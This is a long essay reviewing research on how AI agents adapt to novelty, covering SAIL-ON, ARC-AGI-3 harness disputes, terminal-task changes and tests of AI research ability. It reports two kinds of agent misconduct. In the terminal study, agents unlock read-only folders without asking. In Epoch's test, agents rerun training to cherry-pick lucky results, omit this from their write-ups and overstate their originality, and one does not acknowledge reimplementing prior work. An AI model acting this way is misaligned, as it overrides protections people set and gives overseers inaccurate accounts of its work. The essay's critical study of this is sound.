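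Langley also assumes that changes last long enough to justify long-term learning. But if a robot permanently removed freshly painted stairs from its map, the map would be wrong by morning, when the paint had dried. In the later paper, Langley suggests that a complete theory should let agents revise even their motives, as an injured runner might take up coaching. The owner of a delivery robot would probably not want it to revise its goal of delivering parcels.

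In 2024, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues published an architecture that carries out the loop in a simulated world resembling Minecraft. Birsen explains in *AI capable of handling the unexpected* that it combines symbolic planning with computer vision, reasoning about hypothetical situations, and reinforcement learning. The planner predicts what each action will achieve, and if the result differs, the system searches for a cause and a remedy. When no known action gets past an obstacle, the system uses reinforcement learning to find one that does, which limits slow trial and error to the missing step. The planner can then reuse the new action.

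Other systems divide the work differently. HYDRA, described in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023), looks for a change to its own model that would make its predictions match its observations again. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) combines planning with curiosity-driven exploration for robots that pick up and place objects. Its method needed less practice after a change than earlier hybrids of planning and learning.

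### Why novelty depends on the agent and the task

A monitor needs some way to decide which differences matter. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, call a state of the world novel if even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from it by more than a threshold δ:

min D(past state, new state) > δ

The measure of difference, D, depends on the task. Wet stairs differ greatly from dry ones for a robot on wheels, but hardly at all for a drone that flies up the stairwell. They also aren't novel for a wheeled robot that already encountered them during last summer's redecoration. So no single list of novel situations can hold for every agent.

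Boult and colleagues also separate the state of the world from what the sensors report and what the agent recognises. Applied to the delivery robot, some of their categories look like this:

| Type of novelty | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | The world is new, but the sensor readings are not | Wet paint looks the same as dry paint to the camera |
| Ignored | The world or the readings are new, but the agent does not recognise this | The camera records an unusual gloss, and the robot classifies the surface as ordinary stairs |
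| Faux | The world is familiar, but the readings or the agent's classification suggest otherwise | There is a smear on the lens |
| Managed | The world is new, but performance barely suffers | A thicker carpet slows the wheels, but the usual route is still the best |

Better reasoning may help with ignored novelty, but not with imperceptible novelty.

Surprise is a poor warning sign, as an experiment with CartPole shows. In this standard test problem, a controller pushes a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Boult and colleagues changed the physics but left the controller's simulations unchanged. The controller still balanced the pole as well as before over a wide range of gravity settings and pole lengths. A steady sideways force on the cart reduced its performance, because the force changed which push was right. The important measure is therefore regret, the shortfall from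 the best possible action, but the agent can usually estimate it only after acting.

### What the SAIL-ON programme found

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a programme on this problem from 2019 to 2023. The programme page, *SAIL-ON*, contrasts AI's mastery of Go with its difficulty in adapting to changing weather, unfamiliar terrain and an adversary's surprises. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme worked. Ten teams built agents and six others designed the evaluations. A firewall between the two groups kept the agents' designers from knowing which changes were coming. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three simulated or perceptual domains and a military one. In chess, for example, the board might gain columns, or captured pieces might return to the game after a delay.

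The firewall matters because a researcher who invents both the agent and the surprise has foreseen the surprise, but it does not remove the problem entirely. Langley describes novelty as a set of transformations of an environment's objects, processes and rules. Boult and colleagues object that anything a fixed set of transformations can generate still belongs to a closed world. Xu (2024) similarly warns in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* that partially open worlds may lead researchers back to developing skills for particular problems.

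The evaluators compared each agent with a baseline system that could not adapt. Suppose a baseline robot delivers 90 per cent of its parcels before a change and 40 per cent afterwards, while an adaptive robot delivers 72 per cent afterwards. The adaptive robot's reaction score is its performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it, which is 72/90, or 0.8. A second score is the adaptive robot's share of the two robots' combined performance after the change, which is 72/(72 + 40), or about 0.64. The evaluators also calculated both scores for the first tenth of the period after the change, when a slow learner would do badly.

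Some results fit poorly with the theory behind the loop. Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Characterising the change did not help agents much either. Some agents did well without adapting because their methods did not depend on the detail that had changed.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an agent's results in Monopoly that illustrate this view well. With one type of change at its hardest setting, the agent scored only 32 per cent for detection but won 82 per cent of its games, more than the 76 per cent it won with no change. With another type, it scored 48 per cent for detection and won 29 per cent of its games. The best competing agent scored half as high for detecting that change and won 43 per cent.

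A robot that rang reception whenever a delivery ran late would show the same pattern, since it would cope with wet paint, a flood or a locked door without identifying any of them. This makes explicit diagnosis look less necessary than Langley supposed, at least in games where a mistake only loses points. But a delivery robot that doesn't react until it is late may already have left tracks in wet paint on the stairs.

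The programme did not bring machines up to human level. *NovPhy* (2023) tests agents in a version of the game Angry Birds with altered physics, and Holder and colleagues report that people still did better than the agents. In their review of the field, *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues want systems that not only recover from a disruption but also handle it better each time it occurs, as the immune system does.

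### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the missing ability is planning with a learned model of how the world responds. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a model that takes the current situation and a possible action and predicts what would follow. The agent tries out sequences of actions in the model, scores each outcome and carries out the start of the best-scoring sequence. It then observes the result and plans again. The model predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead of every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the flicker of a lamp.

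On the landing, such a robot could simulate the climb, predict tracks on the steps and choose reception without having practised either option. But its model would have to predict that wet paint marks wheels, and its objective would have to penalize the tracks. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently capable general agent already encodes a model of its surroundings. LeCun's distinctive claim is therefore that designers should build that model separately and make the agent plan with it.

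Meta tested part of the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms that used it to plan picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, succeeding roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the time. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop such models. The money will allow a larger test, but V-JEPA 2's results cover only short arm movements, which are much simpler than deciding what to do with somebody's parcel.

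### Whether adaptation emerges anyway

Supporters of scale can agree that adaptation matters and still deny that it needs separate work. When a language model reads an error message, works out the cause and tries another command, it has detected a problem, diagnosed it and revised its approach, although nobody built a component for any of these steps. SAIL-ON's teams did most of their work before such agents were common, and may have built by hand what larger models learn in training.

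This objection is a strong one against the claim that developers must build special machinery for adaptation. It is much weaker against the claim that testers must measure adaptation separately, because an ability that emerges from training may still vary between equally skilled systems. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents' success on familiar tasks did not reliably predict how well they adapted to changed ones, and that ordinary further training left a large gap. Training on changed tasks narrowed the gap, which suggests that developers can improve adaptation by choosing better training data.

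The evidence is hard to interpret because nobody knows P in Chollet's ratio for a model that has learned from much of the internet. If the model copes at the first attempt, it may have learned quickly or may have seen something similar before. A fair test would need a firewall like SAIL-ON's. People who had no part in training the model would invent the changes and check its training data for close matches. The testers would count the attempts and measure the damage before the model recovered.

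Researchers could run the test on a series of increasingly large models, none of them trained on deliberately changed tasks. If the gap in performance between familiar and changed tasks closed as the models grew, adaptation would be emerging from scale. To find out whether a separate monitor and diagnostic component helps, they could add one to a copy of each model and use the same amount of computing to train another copy further. If the copies with the added component still did better at the largest sizes, that would be good evidence that developers should build adaptation in directly.

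## Does skill carry over to unfamiliar settings?

Two sets of results from 2026 show how AI agents adapt to surprises that their developers did not choose. In one, agents play games whose rules and goals they have to discover. In the other, agents do ordinary computer work after somebody has changed something that the usual solution depends on. For the delivery robot, the games would be like having to work in a strange building without a map or an address, and the computer tasks would be like finding fresh paint on the stairs of its own building.

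### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, launched it in March 2026. Each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels and up to seven actions, according to *Schema* (2026), a study of software that helps models play them. Nobody tells the agent what the actions do or what counts as winning. It has to try actions, see what changes, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize takes its official scores from a separate, semi-private set of games. People can solve all the games.

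The score for a level is

(human actions / agent actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that needs 100 scores 1 per cent and one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same metric for a different set of games and explains how it combines levels. Each level counts in proportion to its number, so in a six-level game the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. An agent that plays the first level of such a game as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores less than 5 per cent. An agent that needs fewer actions than the human reference can score up to 115 per cent on a level. The surplus can make up for a slow level but not for an unsolved one, and no game score can exceed 100 per cent.

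Squaring the ratio also lowers people's scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The metric follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill, but it counts only actions within the game. It leaves out how much the model computes between actions and how much it learned about similar games in training.

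### From below 1 per cent to 100

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The figures below come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal's (2026) *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers the results that the foundation released on 4 December. The two columns of scores differ in how the harness handles the model's memory.

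| Listed in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. It expressed the mechanics of each game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Astra worked out these rules by playing, whereas McCarthy, who wanted machines to reason from explicit rules like these, expected people to supply them.

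ARC Prize's table also gives reason to doubt that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, consists of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on those puzzles and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 on the games. Part of GPT-5.6's low score on the games came from the harness. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November, scored 81.7 per cent on the puzzles and 2.6 per cent on the games. Such a model can find a rule in examples it is given, but it is poor at producing the examples by acting.

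### The dispute over the adapter

A language model usually works out what to do in private written reasoning before it acts. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July, it found that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which contained the model's early observations.

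OpenAI reran the public games after changing the harness to retain the model's reasoning and to summarise long conversations (compaction) instead of cutting off their beginnings. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model generated about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from both the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and the provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations.

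Critics object that adapter scores reflect the software as well as the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many people, including its own reporters, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to Sol's 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

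OpenAI replies that it uses the same settings in its own products and recommends them to its customers. Chollet largely accepted this in July. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every user. He admitted that using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost.

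Chollet's rule seems right for judging whether an agent can cope with an unfamiliar setting. The adapter gives the model no information about the games. It preserves what the model has already worked out, as a human player's memory does. The complaint about rivals is also much weaker now that Google's and Anthropic's best models score above 97 per cent with their own adapters. The standard harness is still better for comparing models, and it produces a different ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails by 2 with adapters.

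More reasoning partly makes up for lost memory. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. The cost of a run fell from about $48,000 to about $26,000, which ARC Prize attributes to the model solving the games in fewer actions. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 98 per cent at every effort level from medium up, for less than $20,000 a run. Adaptability therefore depends on both the model and its harness. A company that moves an agent to software with poorer memory cannot assume that the agent will adapt as well as before.

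### A puzzle of a different kind

ARC Prize keeps its test games hidden, but the kind of game is public knowledge. By the time ARC Prize published *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players and programs had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games. Developers could therefore prepare for this kind of game without seeing the hidden ones.

The foundation's own competition suggests that such preparation helps a lot. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 per cent, using open-source software that runs offline. ARC Prize describes competition entries as purpose-built for its tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 5.8 per cent on the main leaderboard in October. The competition has its own rules and limits on computing, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

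Ning and colleagues offer a better check because they tested many of the same models on a different genre. In their games, modelled on the 2016 video game *The Witness*, the agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When a path breaks a rule, the game highlights the offending cells, and the agent has to infer the rule from such rejections. Each of the 17 private games has 20 levels. The first five introduce the rules on small grids, and the rest mainly require planning on larger ones.

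The harness shows the board as text characters and stores a list of hypotheses that the model can edit. It does not let the model run code. Every model played each game five times, and a run ended when the model failed to solve a level within 300 actions.

The best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 24 per cent of all levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved 23 per cent. These figures understate the models' ability, because a model that got stuck on level five forfeited the next 15. Fable and Astra each averaged between four and five completed levels per run. But Astra finished only 10 of its 85 runs, and 12 of the 18 models never finished a run.

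The scores of three models on the two tests, calculated with the same basic metric, are revealing:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first five levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 and eight times as high as Sol. On the levels that introduce the rules of the Witness games, it did slightly worse than Opus 5 and only a little better than Sol. If Astra had become much better at discovering rules in general, its lead should have appeared here too, so some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 is probably specific to that kind of game. Over all 20 levels, Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol, so its planning skill seems to have carried over better than its skill at finding rules.

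Ning and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and differences between the harnesses may account for part of the pattern. They did not test Astra with a provider adapter, but they did vary the harness for Opus 5. Its score on the first five levels fell from 30.6 to 11.3 with a minimal harness similar to ARC Prize's, and rose to 68.1 with Prime-Agent, which lets the model write and run code. In most of the levels solved with Prime-Agent, a program had searched for the path or generated it. The score was 4.4 when the researchers counted only levels for which the model had produced the moves without code. Prime-Agent has reached 95 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so even this much stronger set-up did worse on the less familiar genre.

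Some failures in unfamiliar settings come mostly from trouble perceiving the setting rather than trouble adapting to it. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text board with a raw grid of pixels, Opus 5's score hardly changed, but the older Opus 4.8's fell by half and Kimi K3's by almost two-thirds, because those two models had trouble reading the board. *DiG-bench* (2026), which imitates five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, also found results consistent with the original games being hard partly because of visual perception.

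Another experiment tested whether models have trouble discovering a game's rules or following them. On eight public Witness games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 without help and 63.6 with general advice about forming and testing hypotheses. When the researchers wrote out the rules, it scored 97.8 and solved every level they tested, so nearly all of its difficulty had been in discovering the rules. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B could make little use of the rules, scoring 8.0 without help and 10.1 with them.

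### Breaking one assumption

Most agents at work will rarely have to learn an entire environment from nothing. More often, one thing will have changed in a place they know. Singh and colleagues studied this case with agents that work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), creates the changes automatically:

1. A model attempts a task several times. The pipeline keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
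2. A model reads the attempts and lists what the successful ones took for granted.
3. A model designs a change that makes one of these assumptions false. The change may affect what the agent observes, what it can do, what it may do, or how the environment responds. The instructions and the grading program stay the same.
4. The pipeline checks that the original reference solution now fails and that a revised one works. The model from the first step must also solve the changed task at least once.
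5. A model reads these attempts, and the pipeline discards the change if any of them succeeded without adapting or by cheating.

GPT-5.5 performed all of the models' roles.

Suppose an agent completed a task and saved the result in a folder called /workspace. The instructions never said the folder was writable, but the agent assumed it was, as most programmers would. AGNI then makes the folder read-only without telling the agent, so the old command fails. The agent will fail the task if it repeats the command, but it can succeed by working out the cause, restoring write access and then saving the file.

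Restoring access counts as a successful adaptation under the study's definition. In a real company, somebody may have locked the folder to protect its contents, and a careful employee would ask before unlocking it. Unlocking it without asking would be like the robot pushing the decorator's barrier aside. Singh and colleagues recognise that an agent may complete a task by taking harmful actions or breaking operating rules, and they recommend that testers judge its behaviour as well as the outcome. But their success rates measure only the outcome, so some successes may involve actions that an owner would not want.

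Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. The average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on Endless Terminals, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on TB-Lite, and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5's rates, in the same order, fell from 97.0 to 74.5, from 93.2 to 71.7 and from 88.8 to 79.7 per cent. The changes targeted assumptions in GPT-5.5's attempts, but they affected the other models too. More than 90 per cent of runs on changed tasks encountered the altered component, and very few succeeded by bypassing it.

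On Endless Terminals, the models differed greatly in how much of their original success they kept:

| Model | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Share of success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 66 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 49 |
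| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 37 |

A model's performance on familiar tasks roughly predicts how well it adapts to change. The four models that did best on the original tasks kept about two-thirds or more of their success when the tasks changed, while the other three kept less than half. But performance on the original tasks is a poor guide for choosing between good models. Between GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that did better on the original tasks coped worse with change.

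A changed task may be harder even for an agent that knows about the change, so the fall in success does not measure adaptation alone. To separate the two effects, Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what was different but not how to deal with it. This recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the lost performance, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across models. Of the average loss of about 31 points, roughly 22 therefore came from having to find out what had changed, and the other 9 from the extra difficulty. Opus 5 showed a similar pattern when it received the rules of the Witness games.

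Agents usually noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6 per cent of its runs and Grok 4.20 in 80.0 per cent. GPT-5.5 then identified the cause in 78.5 per cent of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent. For Grok 4.20, the figures were only 55.3 and 47.1 per cent. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry what had already failed, and they took fewer extra steps before they stopped.

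This supports Langley's emphasis on diagnosis more than the SAIL-ON results did, where characterising a change hardly helped. Diagnosis may work better in a terminal, because a failed command often returns an error message that points to the cause. The evidence is also weaker than the precise figures suggest. A judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled the stages in every run, including GPT-5.5's own, and may have recognised a diagnosis more readily when it was worded in GPT-5.5's style.

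More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 41.5 per cent at low effort to 61.9 per cent at high effort. Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about 4 points lower at high effort.

### Training on changed tasks

If agents fail to adapt because their training environments rarely changed, developers can try changing them. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 terminal tasks. In one version all the tasks were ordinary. In another, the model practised on 4,000 tasks in both their original and their changed form. The researchers then tested it on Endless Terminals tasks that it had not seen:

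| Training | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Share of success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20 |
| Original and changed tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49 |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59 |

Ordinary practice made the model much more skilful, but it still kept only a fifth of its success when the tasks changed. Training on changed tasks raised that share to about half without hurting performance on the original tasks. For the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for particular patterns of these labels raised the score by less than a point in two cases and lowered it by almost 13 points in another.

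The training algorithm also matters. Trained only on unchanged tasks with a different algorithm, ECHO, the model succeeded on 68.7 per cent of original tasks and 26.3 per cent of changed ones, so it kept 38 per cent of its success. This is evidence that practice on unchanged tasks can improve adaptation.

The gains were smaller on tasks less like the training data. On the changed tasks in TB-Lite, a different collection, training on both kinds of task raised the success rate from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent, which is still very low. Ning and colleagues also found a small improvement when they trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 Witness games. Its score on the private games, which use other rules, rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it gained an average of 4.1 points on four outside tests of finding rules and checking hypotheses. A smaller model did not improve with the same training.

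### Learning at scale or a separate ability

GPT-5.5 took both tests. It kept 77 to 90 per cent of its success rate in altered terminals but scored less than half a per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap is due to the ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. The altered terminals were also more familiar. Nearly everything the model had learned about commands and files still applied, and problems such as read-only folders are well documented. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it had to learn even what the buttons did. The contrast fits the claim that large models cope well with new combinations of familiar parts, and it shows that this ability helps much less when the parts are new.

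A few months later, models could learn the games too. GPT-6 Astra played more efficiently than most people in a harness that had no separate components for monitoring, diagnosis or repair. Researchers who want developers to build such components have to explain this result. The adapter did supply a memory, which made a large difference, so design outside the model still matters. But the general-purpose language model did the detecting and diagnosing itself. *Schema*, whose harness helps a model express what it has learned about a game as a program, similarly concludes that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments.

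The case for measuring adaptation separately is much stronger. High scores on static puzzles did not carry over to games, a large lead on one genre of game nearly vanished on another, and the ranking of models on terminal tasks did not hold once the tasks changed. A buyer who wants to know how an agent handles unexpected situations needs to test it in them, preferably in several kinds.

None of these results shows that scale alone makes models adaptable, because successive commercial models differ in training data and methods as well as size, and developers mostly keep the details secret. Singh and colleagues published their study in September 2026, the month GPT-6 came out, but tested only earlier models. The newest models may have closed much of the gap the study found, or they may have improved mainly at games.

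Mistakes also do little harm in both tests, which favours an agent that learns by trial and error. A wrong move in ARC-AGI-3 uses up one action, and a bad command in a terminal test damages only a disposable copy of a computer. According to Live Science, ARC Prize itself cautions that its closed and predictable games do not capture the complexity of the real world.

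## Does skill at well-defined problems carry over to undefined ones?

An agent that starts an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't know the goal, but the game has one, and its software registers when the agent reaches it. Much ordinary work has no such test. If a clinic manager asks an agent to improve the clinic's robot delivery service, the agent must first decide whether that means faster deliveries, lower costs or fewer complaints from nurses. Simon called this kind of problem ill structured. If the manager instead asks for the shortest route for 40 deliveries, a program can compare the agent's answer with other routes.

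In 2026 AI systems solved famous problems whose answers a program can check, but they did much worse when they had to decide what a good answer would be. Models may lack judgement about what matters, or their training may have rewarded only what a program can check. If the second explanation is right, the gap should shrink as automatic judging improves.

### A proof that a program can check

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. Ripples from the rim of a round pond can pile up where they meet in the middle. The conjecture implies that such extreme focusing cannot last, so a wave is much less focused on average over a period than at its most focused moment. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions by 2019. OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and a version in the proof-checking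 language Lean the next day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*.

UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that the result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little space a set of thin tubes pointing in every direction can fill. In three dimensions, it implies that as the tubes' width δ shrinks, the volume they fill falls more slowly than any positive power of δ. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and a mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) called it a once-in-a-century kind of result.

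The proof could not have been in the models' training data, because nobody had found one. But people had already stated the problem exactly, and Lean could verify an answer by checking every step.

A checker of this kind makes even a low success rate useful. Suppose a model proves a hard theorem in 1 attempt out of 100. If it makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

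1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

and Lean will pick out the correct proof. Without a checker, somebody who chose one of the 300 drafts at random would still be right only 1 time in 100.

With an imperfect judge, the benefit depends on how often the judge makes mistakes. Let p be the share of answers that are good, a the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are good is then

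pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 1 answer in 100 is good and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the good ones. If it also accepts 1 bad answer in 10, only 8 per cent of the accepted answers are good. If it accepts 1 bad answer in 1,000, 90 per cent are. These error rates also matter in training, because the judge rewards the bad answers it accepts.

OpenAI's large release of mathematics earlier in October illustrates the value of a strict checker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that an internal model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt telling it to give a full solution even if the problem was open. The model produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

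Lean checks the formal proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, and the formal proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the written argument. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem.

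Lean also doesn't check whether anyone learns from a proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. Explaining why a theorem is true is an undefined problem, and a model can prove the theorem without explaining it.

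### Research with a score to beat

In a test called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI examined whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training improves a language model after its initial training on text.

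Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. The measure was how much of SDPO's improvement an agent achieved:

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the parts of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 per cent. This improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

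Both write-ups overstated the results. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level, so a useless method will appear to work. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the repetition would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described it as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both agents also presented their methods as more original than they were.

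Epoch then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge in its write-up. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results. Neither matched the original method, and Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying out the research.

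This test is only partly undefined, because the agents had a score to improve. Their failure shows that a score alone is not enough. Each trial of a technique required a training run, so the agents could not make thousands of attempts. The score also did not measure whether an improvement was real and original, as Epoch wanted, which is another example of the requirement gap that Krentsel and colleagues describe.

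### Research that experts have to judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a fixed metric. They note that agents already beat people at some research tasks that have one, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. They found two teams whose papers were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. Each team gave an agent its central research question without hinting at a promising approach, then graded the agent's paper as it would a conference submission.

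One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data make the predictions materially worse, but not when the data change harmlessly, just as the delivery robot should react to wet paint but not to new posters.

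For the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use per paper, extra computing for experiments, and web access. The agents did all the engineering. They also reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People only patched a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

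The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. In the alarm study, the agent tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy and found that the agent's alternative method largely repeated published work.

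David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its traits and had used small training sets without justifying them. It also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could overstate its control of the trait. Africa saw little practical use in the result because the agent's method was no better than an existing alternative of equal capacity. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

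The agents had started well, with early ideas that resembled the authors' own, but they discarded the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to them, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

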